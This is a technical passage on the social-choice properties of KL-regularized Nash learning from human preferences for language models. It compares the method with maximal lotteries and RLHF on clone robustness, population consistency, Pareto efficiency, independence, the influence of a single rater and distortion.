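Nash equilibrium is the only rule that satisfies all three axioms and always permits at least one profile. The half of the theorem that excludes everything except equilibria also holds within two-player zero-sum games. Any rule that selects only some of the Nash equilibria therefore breaks an axiom. The zero-penalty limit of the regularized game is such a rule, because it picks the equilibrium closest to the reference.

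When the KL penalty is positive, the regularized equilibrium satisfies rationality because every response keeps some probability. It fails consequentialism because the ratios between copies' probabilities must match those in the reference policy. A developer might try to fix this by giving each distinct response an equal share of the reference probability and allowing any split of that share among its copies. The theorem implies that this rule violates consistency, as an example with two responses shows.

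Suppose one group of raters is evenly divided between a and b. The two responses are copies in that group's matrix, so the repaired rule permits every split between them, including 73–27. A second group of the same size prefers a by 60 to 40, and the rule gives 73–27 at τ = 0.1. The pooled raters prefer a by 55 to 45, so the rule gives 62–38 at the same τ and excludes the 73–27 split that it permits for each group separately.

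Brandl and Brandt also prove an approximate version, in which a rule may violate each axiom by a small amount δ. Copying a player's action may shift the permitted strategies by up to δ, but the action's probability can still be split between the copies in any way. A profile that the rule permits in several games must lie within δ of a permitted profile in any weighted average of those games. Actions that are worse than another by at least δ, whatever the other players do, can be played with probability at most, say, one half.

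The theorem concerns ε-equilibria, profiles from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any rule meeting the three axioms to within δ permits only ε-equilibria. Payoffs must be scaled to run from 0 to 1, since otherwise multiplying them by a large enough number would make any gain exceed ε. The theorem also assumes that the rule treats all labels alike, but whether this condition is necessary is an open question.

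Since δ depends on ε and not on the rule, a rule that treats labels alike but is sometimes far from equilibrium cannot satisfy all three axioms even approximately. The repaired rule is such a rule when the penalty is strong. If every rater prefers a to b, it still gives each response nearly half the probability, so a rival that always gives a wins almost 75% of comparisons. The repaired rule satisfies consequentialism exactly, so it must violate consistency or rationality by more than some fixed amount.

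A rule whose output is close to equilibrium can still shift probability between responses when a near-duplicate is added. In the example where B₂ is a worse version of B, the limit as the KL penalty goes to zero is an exact equilibrium, yet adding B₂ moves 17 percentage points of probability from B to A.

### Handling duplicates by design

Several methods protect against duplicates by measuring how similar the alternatives are. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, do this for reward models. They represent each alternative by a vector of features, such as a text embedding, and assume that raters value similar alternatives similarly. A method is robust to approximate clones if, given enough comparisons, adding an alternative close enough to an existing one changes the learned rewards by an arbitrarily small amount. They prove that the standard way of fitting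 rewards, maximum likelihood with a penalty on large rewards, is not robust in this sense.

Their remedy is to weight each alternative by the share of the feature space that lies closer to it than to any other alternative. In one of their examples, three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third corner lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third corner and its copy share the remaining 0.42. With these weights, the fitted rewards are robust and rank the alternatives by weighted average win rate. That average is the Borda score against a reference policy whose probabilities are the weights, so the method in effect makes near-copies share reference probability.

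Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on descriptions of Paris that stressed food, art or romance, using GPT-4o mini to write the texts and simulate three types of rater. Under the standard method, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art had the highest after they added near-copies. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards in both cases. They present this as an illustration and leave open how often clones distort real datasets. Clones can also still affect the policy when the rewards are robust to them, because the KL penalty in the next training step uses the original reference, and any extra probability the reference gives to copies carries over to the policy.

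In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) rate models through a game in which two players choose models and a third chooses prompts. They find an equilibrium by gradually weakening a KL penalty towards a target strategy, which serves as the reference. If the target is uniform and one of two strategies is listed b times, its copies together start with b/(1 + b) of the probability. They therefore choose the target using affinity entropy, a measure that counts strategies with the same payoffs as one. This makes the target depend on the payoffs as well as on the list of strategies, whereas the argument about three tied responses assumed that the reference depends only on the list.

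Liu and colleagues tested 17 language models on 500 prompts, then added up to 500 redundant prompts chosen to make Gemini 1.5 Pro look bad. Its position fell sharply under Elo ratings, which are based on average performance, but it stayed first under the equilibrium ratings. With ordinary entropy, redundant prompts did change the equilibrium ratings. The guarantee that copies leave the ratings unchanged covers only exact copies, though they report that near-copies changed the ratings gradually. Gemini 1.5 Pro was itself the judge, so the experiment is better evidence about the stability of the ratings than about which model is best.

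*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to divide probability among copies. It rates each strategy by how much a player would gain or lose by switching to it from an equilibrium in which players may coordinate their choices, a broader kind than Nash's. Among these equilibria, the algorithm minimizes the largest gain from switching, fixes it, then repeats this for the remaining strategies. A copy duplicates an existing constraint and adds ways of dividing probability that change no one's gain, so all the ratings stay the same. The method works for any number of players, and in two-player zero-sum games it ranks strategies by their average payoff against an equilibrium strategy.

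Such ratings can be used to rank responses or choose between finished models. But a language model in training must assign a probability to every text, so its developer still has to decide, by choosing the reference policy, how much probability each group of similar texts should start with.

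## Population consistency and the pooling of raters

Developers often combine comparisons from several groups of raters, such as speakers of different languages. If each group alone would yield the same lottery, population consistency requires the combined comparisons to yield it too. The regularized equilibrium satisfies this axiom exactly, a result that Ma and colleagues credit to Korkmaz.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose two groups have margins M₁ and M₂ and share the equilibrium π under the same reference μ and the same τ. Taking logarithms in the fixed-point equation gives, for each group i,

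τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) = (Mᵢπ)(y) + τ KL(π, μ).

Only the term (Mᵢπ)(y) involves the raters, so it must be the same for both groups. If group one makes up a share λ of the pool, the pooled margins are λM₁ + (1 − λ)M₂. For a fixed π the score is linear in the margins, so the pool gives every response the same score as each group does. So π satisfies the pool's equation, and since the equilibrium is unique, π is the pool's equilibrium. The same argument works for any number of groups and any weights.

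This is slightly more than the axiom demands. Brandl and Brandt describe a stronger version, called reinforcement, under which the pool must return exactly the lotteries that both groups return. A rule with a single equilibrium meets reinforcement automatically.

For example, let the reference be even and τ = 0.1, and take these margins:

| Margin | Group one | Group two | Equal pool |
|---|---|---|---|
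| a over b | 0.035 | 0.115 | 0.075 |
| a over c | 0.116 | −0.004 | 0.056 |
| b over c | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In all three columns, the average margins are 0.0337 for a, −0.0175 for b and −0.058 for c against a policy that chooses a 50% of the time, b 30% and c 20%. The fixed-point equation then requires odds of exp(0.512) = 1.67 for a against b and exp(0.405) = 1.5 for b against c. The policy has these odds, so it is the equilibrium for both groups and for the pool.

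These groups have different maximal lotteries, so groups can choose the same lottery under the KL penalty but disagree without it. In group one, a is a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. In group two, c narrowly beats a, which creates a cycle, and the maximal lottery puts 63% on a, 1% on b and 36% on c.

### Groups that almost agree

Exact agreement between groups would be a coincidence, so it matters what happens when they nearly agree. Let π₁ be group one's equilibrium and π the pool's. Subtracting their equations, multiplying by π(y) − π₁(y) and summing, as in the uniqueness proof, gives

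τ [KL(π, π₁) + KL(π₁, π)] = (1 − λ) Σ (π(y) − π₁(y)) ((M₂ − M₁)π₁)(y).

Pinsker's inequality implies that the bracket on the left is at least the square of the total absolute difference in probability between π and π₁. The total difference is therefore at most (1 − λ)δ/τ, where δ is the largest gap between the two groups' scores for any response against π₁.

Maximal lotteries have no such protection. Suppose that in group one, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 60 to 40. In group two, b beats a by 58 to 42, a beats c by 62 to 38 and c beats b by 60 to 40. When the groups are pooled with equal weight, the cycles nearly cancel, leaving b and c tied and a ahead of both by 51 to 49. The table shows the probability of a with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1.

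| Rule | Group one | Group two | Equal pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Regularized equilibrium | 33.3% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| Regularized equilibrium, counting only who has the majority | 33.3% | 33.3% | 98.7% |

The maximal lottery does not violate population consistency here, because the groups' lotteries differ in how they treat b and c. But the axiom does not predict the jump. The regularized equilibrium barely moves, with a total distance from group one's equilibrium of 0.045, within the bound of 0.067.

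The last row violates the axiom. Its payoff function, taken from the discussion of Condorcet winners, treats every majority as unanimous. Each group's preferences then form a cycle with equal payoffs, so each group's policy gives every response a probability of one third, but the pooled policy gives almost all the probability to response *a*. The linearity proof fails because the pooled payoffs are no longer an average of the groups' payoffs. A developer who discards the size of majorities to help the Condorcet winner gives up population consistency.

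### Groups with the same winner

Population consistency applies less often under the KL penalty. Any two groups with the same Condorcet winner share a maximal lottery, however different their majorities. With two responses, the same reference and the same τ, they share a regularized equilibrium only if their majorities are exactly equal. Suppose one group prefers a to b by 60 to 40 and the other by 70 to 30. With an even reference and τ = 0.1, the first group's equilibrium puts 73% on a and the second's puts 88%. Pooling the groups equally gives 82%, a sensible compromise that the axiom does not require because the two groups' equilibria differ.

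With three responses, two groups with different margins can share an equilibrium, but only if the differences between their margins for a over b, b over c and c over a are in the same proportions as the equilibrium probabilities of c, a and b. In the first example, these differences are 0.08, 0.2 and 0.12, and the probabilities of c, a and b are 20%, 50% and 30%.

Two groups with the same Condorcet winner still keep one guarantee when they are pooled. If the winner beats every other response by at least d₁ in one group and d₂ in the other, it beats every other response by at least λd₁ + (1 − λ)d₂ in the pool. The earlier odds bound applies with this margin, so the pool's guarantee is at least as good as the weaker group's.

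### Raters who flip coins

A maximal lottery depends only on the signs of the sums M(p,q), so multiplying every margin by the same positive number does not change the lottery. With a penalty, halving every margin has the same effect as doubling τ.

Suppose raters prefer a to b by 60 to 40, the reference policy gives both options equal probability, and τ = 0.05. The equilibrium then chooses a with probability 88%. If an equal number of raters who answer by flipping a coin join the pool, the majority for a shrinks to 55–45 and the probability of a falls to 73%. The maximal lottery chooses a with probability 100% in both cases.

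Population consistency explains why coin-flippers cannot move a maximal lottery. They tie every pair, so every lottery is maximal for them, including the one that is maximal for the other raters. That lottery must therefore remain maximal when the two groups are pooled. Under the KL penalty, however, the coin-flippers' only equilibrium is the reference model, where training starts, so careless labelling keeps the trained model closer to it. A developer who knew what share of answers was random could compensate by lowering τ in proportion, but the share may differ between prompts.

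Copying every rater has no effect because the entries of P are shares of raters. Brandl and Brandt define margins as differences in the number of voters, which works equally well for maximal lotteries. But in the regularized game, such counts would weaken the penalty with every new rater.

Coin-flippers also show how little the axiom covers. In the earlier example, the Condorcet winner c beats a by 95 to 5 and b by 51 to 49, a and b tie, and the reference gives c 5%, a 85% and b 10%. Suppose τ is 1/60, group one consists of these raters, and group two has the same preferences but adds two coin-flippers for every real rater, which cuts its margins to a third. Then c gets 47.7% in each group but only 43.6% when the groups are pooled equally. The axiom permits this because the two groups divide the remaining probability differently, with a getting about 6% in group two and almost nothing in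 group one.

### A fixed budget

Replacing the penalty with the budget described earlier, which caps each player's divergence from the reference at B, removes this sensitivity. A policy π within the budget is a solution if M(π,q) ≥ 0 for every q within the budget. A solution exists by the same minimax argument as in the plain game. Ma and colleagues similarly point out that limiting the cost of the agents a policy uses keeps the game symmetric when the limit applies to both players.

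Population consistency follows directly. If M₁(π,q) and M₂(π,q) are both at least zero for every permitted q, so is any weighted average of them. Multiplying the margins by a positive number does not change their signs, so the set of solutions does not depend on their scale. In the 60–40 example, τ = 0.05 corresponds to a budget of 0.328. With this budget, a gets 88% both before and after the coin-flippers join. The equivalent penalty falls from 0.05 to 0.025, which offsets the smaller majority.

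Suppose two groups have the same solution, the first at penalty τ₁ and the second at penalty τ₂. Averaging their fixed-point equations with weights λ and 1 − λ shows that the pool has this solution at penalty λτ₁ + (1 − λ)τ₂. If τ₁ ≠ τ₂, this penalty depends on λ, so a fixed penalty generally does not preserve the shared solution.

The solution for a given budget is unique unless a maximal lottery lies within the budget. If there were two solutions, their average would also be a solution, and it would lie strictly inside the budget because KL divergence is strictly convex. Any solution strictly inside the budget is a maximal lottery among the responses that the reference can give. Otherwise some rival would beat it, and mixing in a small enough share of that rival would produce a lottery that stays within the budget and still beats it. Once the budget is large enough to include maximal lotteries,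 they are the only solutions. A Condorcet winner c therefore gets all the probability if B is at least log(1/μ(c)).

Ignoring scale makes the result unstable when the vote is close. With the budget of 0.328, a majority of 50.1% raises the probability of a to 88%, as a unanimous vote would, and a handful of changed votes would drop it to 12%. Under the penalty, narrow majorities have small effects. A developer therefore has to choose between the penalty, under which random answers weaken the majority's effect, and the budget, under which a small majority can change the policy sharply.

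The training method also affects how well a policy uses its budget. Gölz and colleagues give an example in which the reference splits nearly all its probability evenly between a and b, and a budget of log 2 lets the policy concentrate on either. RLHF puts almost all the probability on b, although raters get far more utility from a on average. The example relies on sampling comparisons from a distribution very different from the reference. Halpern and colleagues report that the regularized equilibrium keeps the best possible worst-case guarantee at every penalty. This guarantee is relative to the policy with the highest average utility among those no further from the reference than the equilibrium is.

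### Groups that start from different models

Two institutions may train from different starting models before pooling their raters. Suppose they use references μ₁ and μ₂ with the same τ and reach the same equilibrium π. Averaging their equations gives

τ log π(y) = τ [λ log μ₁(y) + (1 − λ) log μ₂(y)] + the pooled score of y + a constant.

This is the fixed-point equation for a pooled reference proportional to the weighted geometric mean μ₁(y)^λ μ₂(y)^(1 − λ). No other reference satisfies this equation, because μ(y) must be proportional to π(y) exp(−(Mπ)(y)/τ), which π, τ and the pooled margins determine.

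The ordinary average of the references can give a very different answer. Suppose that, at τ = 0.1, one group starts from a reference that puts 1% on a, and prefers a to b by 96 to 4. The other starts from an even reference and is evenly split. Both groups end with almost exactly 50% on a. Pooled equally, they prefer a by 73 to 27. With the geometric mean of the references, the pool starts with 9% on a and again ends at 50%. With the ordinary average, it starts with 25.5% and ends at 77%.

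Developers can use the geometric mean of several models without computing it, because Vojnović shows that averaging the penalties for diverging from each model is the same, up to a constant, as one penalty for diverging from their geometric mean. But the geometric mean gives zero probability to any response that one of the models never produces. As the earlier example with two wordings showed, it also lowers an answer's total probability when the models favour different wordings of it. Pooling references consistently therefore puts answers with many wordings at a disadvantage.

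Groups with different references rarely agree. Vojnović counts the conditions under which several agents, each with its own preferences, reference and penalty, hold the same policy in equilibrium. If any two agents differ, there are more equations than unknowns. Different references can still lead to the same policy if the preferences compensate, as in the example. Agents with the same preferences and reference but different penalties normally cannot agree, since each moves a different distance from the reference.

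### Networks that choose their own weights

In the cases above, someone decides how much each group counts. Vojnović studies networks of agents in which the weights come from the training process. Each agent has its own raters and divides its attention among some of the other agents, whose policies it observes. In every round it switches to the policy that maximizes the win rate against an opponent minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The reference may be the agent's fixed starting model or the geometric mean of the policies it observes. The opponent may be a fixed policy or the ordinary average of the policies it observes.

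| Reference | Opponent | Outcome | Weight of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Each agent trains alone | No pooling |
| Observed | Fixed | All settle on the response with the highest weighted total reward | Influence divided by penalty |
| Fixed | Observed | Agents generally keep different policies, whose weighted mean is an approximate maximal lottery | Any weights |
| Observed | Observed | The collective policy, averaged over rounds, is an approximate maximal lottery | Influence divided by penalty |

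An agent's influence is its share of the network's long-run attention, measured as the fraction of time a random walk spends at that agent. At each step, the walk moves from the current agent to one that agent observes, with probabilities equal to the current agent's attention. These results require that every agent can eventually affect every other.

The choice of opponent can reverse the result. In one of Vojnović's examples, a central agent with a quarter of the influence values response a at 6 and b at 0, while two others value a at 0 and b at 1, and all have the same penalty. With observed references and fixed rewards, a wins by 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 to 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. When the agents compete against one another's policies, only win rates count. The central agent's near-certain preference for a is then worth at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the others' 73–27 preference for b is worth 0.75 ×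 0.23 = 0.17, so b wins. An agent can also raise its own weight by multiplying its rewards when fixed rewards are used, whereas using win rates limits its contribution.

When the references and observed opponents are fixed, the weighted mean of the agents' equilibrium policies wins at least 1/2 − ε of comparisons against any rival, as judged by raters pooled with the same weights. The error ε is at most the weighted average of each agent's penalty times log(1/μ_min), plus one and a half times the largest total difference between an agent's policy and the mean. With three equally likely responses, penalties of 0.1 and a largest difference of 0.1, ε is at most 0.26. The theorem holds for every choice of weights, so the network gives no reason to prefer one weighting of the raters over another. Vojnović also proves that training converges when every penalty exceeds 1/2, but with three or more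 responses, such penalties push the first term alone above 1/2, so the theorem no longer guarantees any wins.

When both roles are observed, the penalty has the opposite effect. The reference moves every round, so a stronger penalty makes each step smaller, which improves the average policy. If the agents agree, share a penalty of 10 and start with uniform policies over three responses, then after 1,000 rounds the average collective policy wins at least 47.6% of comparisons against any rival. Disagreement among the agents weakens this bound. The bound applies to a weighted geometric mean of the agents' policies, averaged over all rounds. No agent ever uses this averaged policy, and the bound does not cover any single checkpoint.

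Vojnović tested the weights on three copies of a small language model, but only for observed references with fixed rewards. Each copy learned to favour a different quality in human-rated answers. The central model had the largest weight in both runs, in one because of its weak penalty and in the other because of the attention it received. After 25 rounds, the collective policy favoured the predicted answer on 94% and 93% of the prompts where weighted and unweighted totals disagreed. The models chose between two given answers per prompt, so the test did not cover freely written text.

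These weights need not reflect how many raters each agent has. If each follower of a central model gives it twice the share of attention that it gives to all its followers combined, the central model has two thirds of the influence, whether it has ten followers or ten thousand. With equal penalties and observed references, its preference data, including any errors, then gets two thirds of the weight in the pool of raters.

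## Efficiency, independence and the influence of one rater

Most of the results so far count against the KL penalty. However, in the 2026 conference paper *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, Ezgi Korkmaz concludes that the penalty improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, while the Borda rule still fails key axioms when regularized. On this view, social choice theory supports practical Nash methods over standard RLHF.

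Ma and colleagues list four properties that Korkmaz establishes for the KL-regularized equilibrium in a paper they cite as *The Axiomatic Value of Regularization in AI Alignment from Human Preferences*. The equilibrium is population consistent, independent of irrelevant alternatives and approximately strategy-proof, and it satisfies a version of Pareto optimality adapted to the penalty. Ma and colleagues warn that these guarantees depend on the penalty and do not hold for strongly convex penalties in general.

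Population consistency holds exactly, by the earlier linearity argument. Ma and colleagues do not formally define the other three properties, and each has several reasonable definitions. The fixed-point equation shows which of those definitions the equilibrium satisfies.

### When every rater agrees

Suppose every rater prefers a to b. Pareto efficiency, in its usual form, then requires b to have probability zero.

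Maximal lotteries satisfy this. A rater who ranks a above b also ranks a above everything that b beats, so M(a,z) ≥ M(b,z) for every response z. When the opponent draws a or b, a does better than b by exactly 1/2. Against any policy π, therefore,

(Mπ)(a) − (Mπ)(b) ≥ (π(a) + π(b))/2.

No response beats a maximal lottery p, and every response that has positive probability under p breaks even against it. If b had positive probability, then b would break even, and a, which does better than b against p, would beat p. This is impossible, so b has zero probability under p.

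With a KL penalty, b keeps at least μ(b)e^(−1/(2τ)), so the usual form of the axiom fails. Putting the same inequality into the fixed-point equation gives a relative form:

π(a)/μ(a) ≥ [π(b)/μ(b)] × exp((π(a) + π(b))/(2τ)).

Training always raises the probability of a relative to b, but the size of the increase depends on how probable the two responses are. With τ = 0.1, the ratio of a to b grows by a factor of 148 if they are the only responses. If their combined probability is 2%, the guaranteed factor is only 1.11, and the actual factor is no larger when a and b form a component. Even a factor of 148 can leave b more probable than a. If there are only two responses and a has probability 0.5% under the reference, a ends at 43% and b at 57%, although nobody prefers b.

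The relative form does not distinguish the preference game from reward-based methods. IPO's target, the best reply to the reference, satisfies the same inequality with μ(a) + μ(b) in the exponent. RLHF's fitted rewards also rank a above b, because a has the higher Borda score.

Efficiency can also apply to whole policies. Suppose every rater prefers a draw from some policy q to a draw from the equilibrium π more than half the time. Then P(π,q) is below 1/2, and the basic inequality implies that q is further from the reference than π. So no policy at least as close to the reference as π is better for everyone.

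IPO can fail this test even when all raters have the same ranking. Suppose they rank three responses a, b, c, the reference is uniform and τ = 0.5. IPO gives the responses probabilities of 56.3%, 28.9% and 14.8%. A policy with 57.7%, 25.5% and 16.8% is slightly closer to the reference, yet every rater prefers its draws to IPO's 50.2% of the time. The difference is tiny, but it shows that a method with a fixed opponent can move further from the reference than it needs to.

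### Independence of other responses

In social choice theory, independence of irrelevant alternatives usually means that opinions about unavailable responses should not affect the choice among available ones. In models of individual choice, the same term means that adding or removing a response leaves the odds between any two others unchanged.

The regularized equilibrium does not depend on unavailable responses if the reference for each menu, or list of available responses, is the starting model's distribution rescaled to that menu. The fixed-point equation then contains only margins and reference probabilities for responses on the menu. Maximal lotteries also depend only on margins within the menu, so the penalty does not improve independence. Maura-Rivero and colleagues already list robustness to irrelevant alternatives among the advantages of maximal lotteries over RLHF.

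This property applies when the developer solves the game again for each menu, not when the developer trains a model once and then filters it. In the 100-rater example, c narrowly beats both a and b, and a beats b by 95 to 5. At τ = 0.2 with an even reference, the equilibrium gave c 43.2%, a 44.4% and b 12.4%. If a filter then blocks b and rescales the other two, c gets 49.3%, whereas training on a and c alone would give c 56.2%. The filtered policy still favours a because a did so well against b, which is no longer available.

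The same numbers show that constant ratios fail. The odds of c against a are 1.28 without b and 0.97 with it. For any two responses a and b, the fixed-point equation gives

τ log[(π(a)/π(b))/(μ(a)/μ(b))] = M(a,b)(π(a) + π(b)) + Σ π(z)[M(a,z) − M(b,z)],

where the sum runs over the other responses z. A new response makes a and b rarer, which weakens the effect of their direct contest, and it also matters which of them does better against the newcomer.

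Constant ratios hold on every menu exactly when margins add up along chains, so that M(a,b) + M(b,z) = M(a,z). This condition is necessary because, if ratios are constant, the odds of a against b times the odds of b against z must equal the odds of a against z, and with two responses each of these odds depends on a single margin. It is sufficient because the right side of the equation then reduces to M(a,b). Real majorities often cannot meet this condition. For example, if a beat b by 80 to 20 and b beat z by 80 to 20, a would need 110% of the vote against z.

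RLHF keeps constant ratios once its rewards are fixed, but this may not be an advantage. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that algorithms based on models that assume constant ratios can encourage responses that conflict with people's preferences. It also argues that the assumption hinders the development of new ways to question raters and new learning algorithms.

A weaker requirement, called regularity, is that adding a response should never make an existing one more likely. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) proves that maximal lotteries violate it. If two of three voters prefer the first of two alternatives, the second has probability zero. Adding a third alternative that completes a cycle raises the second's probability to one third. With KL regularization at τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference on each menu, that probability still rises, from 15.9% to 33.3%. When τ is above 0.24, it falls instead,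 because the second alternative loses more from the drop in its reference probability, from one half to one third, than it gains from the cycle.

### What one rater can change

Suppose one of n raters changes their ranking, which moves the equilibrium from π₁ to π. No margin changes by more than 1/n, so no response's average margin against π₁ rises or falls by more than 1/n. Let T be the total variation distance between the two equilibria, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of responses. The identity from the comparison of groups that almost agree becomes

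τ [KL(π, π₁) + KL(π₁, π)] = Σ (π(y) − π₁(y)) × (change in y's average margin against π₁).

By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence is at least 2T², so the left side is at least 4τT². On the right, an amount T of probability moves between responses whose margin changes differ by at most 2/n, so the right side is at most 2T/n. It follows that

T ≤ 1/(2nτ).

With n = 100 raters and τ = 0.1, one rater can move at most five percentage points of probability. If there are only two responses, the closed form for the equilibrium lowers the limit to 1/(4nτ).

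A maximal lottery has no such limit on one rater's influence. If 51 of 101 raters prefer a to b, it always chooses a, and if one of the 51 changes sides, it always chooses b. With an even reference and τ = 0.1, the same switch lowers the regularized equilibrium's probability of a from 51.2% to 48.8%. Ma and colleagues use a vanishingly small lead to make the same point about the unregularized game. They also prove more generally that the equilibrium moves by no more than the change in payoffs divided by the strength of the penalty's curvature. Their theorem assumes a penalty with finite slope everywhere. The KL divergence has infinite slope at probability zero, but the argument above still works because the equilibrium gives positive probability to every response that the reference can give.

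The bound also limits how much a rater can gain by reporting false preferences. A rule is strategy-proof if no rater can ever gain this way. If a rater's utilities for the responses run from 0 to 1, shifting probability mass T between responses changes the rater's expected utility by at most T. A false report can therefore gain the rater at most 1/(2nτ), whatever the other raters report.

A rater can still gain slightly by misreporting. In the population behind the 65/60/55 cycle, 20 of the 100 raters rank the responses c, a, b. Suppose one of them values c at 1, a at 0.9 and b at 0. At τ = 0.1 with an even reference, an honest report gives probabilities of 42.2% for a, 25.1% for b and 32.7% for c, and an expected utility of 0.707. Falsely ranking a above c changes the probabilities to 43.6%, 24.5% and 31.9%, and raises the expected utility to 0.711. Under the maximal lottery, the same lie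 raises the rater's expected utility from 0.80 to 0.83, a gain about six times as large. Part of that gain comes from c becoming more likely even though the rater ranked it lower, because c's smaller margin over a reduces the probability of b, the response that beats c.

Standard RLHF has no comparable bound, because its reward gaps have no upper limit. Suppose 100 raters compare two responses, the reference policy gives both equal probability, and the KL penalty is 4. In close contests, this penalty corresponds to τ = 1 in the game. If all 100 raters agree, the losing response gets probability zero. If one dissents, the fitted odds are 99 to 1 and the losing response gets 24%. In the game at τ = 1, the dissenter raises its probability only from 37.8% to 38.0%. IPO uses win rates directly and avoids this sensitivity to one rater, so the result of comparing regularized Borda with regularized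 Nash learning depends on which version of Borda is used.

When the penalty is weak, the one-rater bound is informative only with many raters. At τ = 0.008, the strength that Munos and colleagues chose for summarization, it rules out nothing with 62 raters or fewer, and with 1,000 it allows a shift of up to six percentage points. Halpern and colleagues point out that real feedback covers only a sparse set of comparisons from a small subset of evaluators, so a preference model must generalize from them. One rater's answers can then change the predicted margins on many prompts by more than 1/n. The bound limits only how much the equilibrium changes in response to those margins.

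### Equal treatment of responses

The reference limits raters' influence on the outcome but also has a large influence on it. A rule is neutral if, whenever all raters exchange a and b in their rankings, it exchanges the probabilities of a and b. Maximal lotteries are neutral. The regularized equilibrium is neutral only if the reference is uniform.

In the earlier two-response example, with τ = 0.1 and a reference probability of 10% for a, 60% support raised the probability of a to only 23%. The same support for b would give b 96%. Lowering the reference probability of a from 50% to 10% has the same effect as 22 of 100 raters switching from a to b, which is far more than any single rater could achieve.

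Xiao and colleagues describe this kind of inherited bias in RLHF. Their target is a policy proportional to exp(r(y)), but with τ = 1, RLHF's policy is proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)), where the extra factor μ(y) is the reference probability. They conclude that the KL penalty itself introduces the bias, so more accurate rewards would not remove it. The objection also applies to the preference game, because the fixed-point equation has the same factor μ(y).

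A uniform reference would restore neutrality, but it would be useless over the set of all possible texts, because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish and the penalty would pull the model towards them. Developers want the reference to favour fluent text. But the same reference may also favour one political opinion, dialect or style over another, and the penalty preserves those leanings just as strongly.

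A weaker form of neutrality still holds. If relabelling the responses also exchanges their reference probabilities, their equilibrium probabilities are exchanged too. The rule therefore treats responses differently only because of the raters' preferences and the reference policy. Raters whose preferred response has a low reference probability are still at a disadvantage.

### Average utility within the same distance

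Axioms do not measure how much raters benefit from the outcome, so Gölz and colleagues use distortion, a standard measure in social choice theory. In their model, each rater has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the Bradley–Terry formula and β measures how reliably raters pick the response better for them. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach to the average utility of the policy the method returns.

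Some distortion is unavoidable, because comparisons do not reveal how much people care. Let β = 5, and suppose that 1% of raters value a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 99% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.004. The minority almost always picks a, and the majority picks it very slightly less than half the time, so every pair of responses ties overall. Yet a has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other response. With one comparison per rater, no method can find a, because the data would look the same if another response were in its place.

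Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning has the lowest distortion possible under these conditions. Their proof rests on two straight-line limits on the win rate. Write U for average utility, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. Then

M(x,y) ≤ β [U(x)/4 − ℓ U(y)].

For a rater with u(x) ≥ u(y), this holds because the slope of σ is never more than 1/4. For a rater with u(x) < u(y), it holds because σ lies below the line joining its values at utility differences of −1 and 0, and that line has slope βℓ. Averaging over raters gives the inequality.

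Now let π be the regularized equilibrium and let q be the policy with the highest average utility among those no further from the reference. The basic inequality gives M(π,q) ≥ 0, so U(π)/4 ≥ ℓ U(q), and therefore

U(π) ≥ 4ℓ U(q) = (2/β) × [(1 − e^(−β))/(1 + e^(−β))] × U(q).

The table gives this guarantee for several values of β. For comparison, it also gives the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the Borda rule without a KL limit, which is the square of the first.

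| β | Chance of preferring utility 1 to utility 0 | Nash learning guarantees | Borda guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 92.4% | 85.4% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 76.2% | 58.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 20.0% | 4.0% |

The Nash guarantee holds for every reference and every τ. RLHF does much worse under a KL limit. Its distortion grows exponentially in β in examples like the earlier one with a budget of log 2. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the reference itself.

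The guarantee is weakest when raters choose most reliably. When β is high, even small differences in utility lead to near-certain choices, so a rater's answer reveals less about how much the difference matters.

How efficient a policy looks depends heavily on the benchmark. Suppose there are two responses, every rater values a at 1 and b at 0, β is 5, and the reference policy chooses a with probability 0.1%. The equilibrium chooses a with probability 12.2% at τ = 0.1 and 0.16% at τ = 1, whereas a policy that always chose a would have an average utility of 1. But Gölz and colleagues compare a policy only with those at least as close to the reference. Any policy that chose a more often than the equilibrium would be further away, so both equilibria are perfect by this benchmark. An untrained model is perfect too, since no other policy is as close to the reference.

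The benchmark is still useful for comparing methods because it separates the direction of training from the distance. Once developers have decided how far the model may move, they can check whether a method uses that distance well, and Nash learning does. The guarantee doesn't help them choose the distance.

For a policy q that is further from the reference, the same proof gives a weaker guarantee:

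U(π) ≥ 4ℓ U(q) − (4τ/β) × [KL(q, μ) − KL(π, μ)].

With β = 5 and τ = 0.1, each additional unit of divergence lowers the guarantee by 0.08. The policy that always gives *a* has a divergence of 6.9, so the guarantee against it is vacuous.

### Improvement and loss

Some of the gains and losses are inseparable, because a developer who wants to limit each rater's influence has to give up Condorcet consistency, whatever the penalty. With two responses and an odd number of raters, a Condorcet-consistent rule must give the majority's choice all the probability. When the majority is a single vote, one rater can shift all of that probability to the other response by switching sides. No such rule can therefore satisfy a bound on influence like 1/(2nτ) once n is large enough for the bound to be below 1.

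The other three properties on Ma and colleagues' list are harder to count as improvements under the definitions tested here, because maximal lotteries already ignore unavailable responses, satisfy population consistency and satisfy the stricter form of Pareto efficiency. Only the limit on one rater's influence is new. If "improves" means that the rule gains a property it lacked, Korkmaz's claim holds for approximate strategy-proofness. For Pareto efficiency, it holds only under a definition that allows for the reference.

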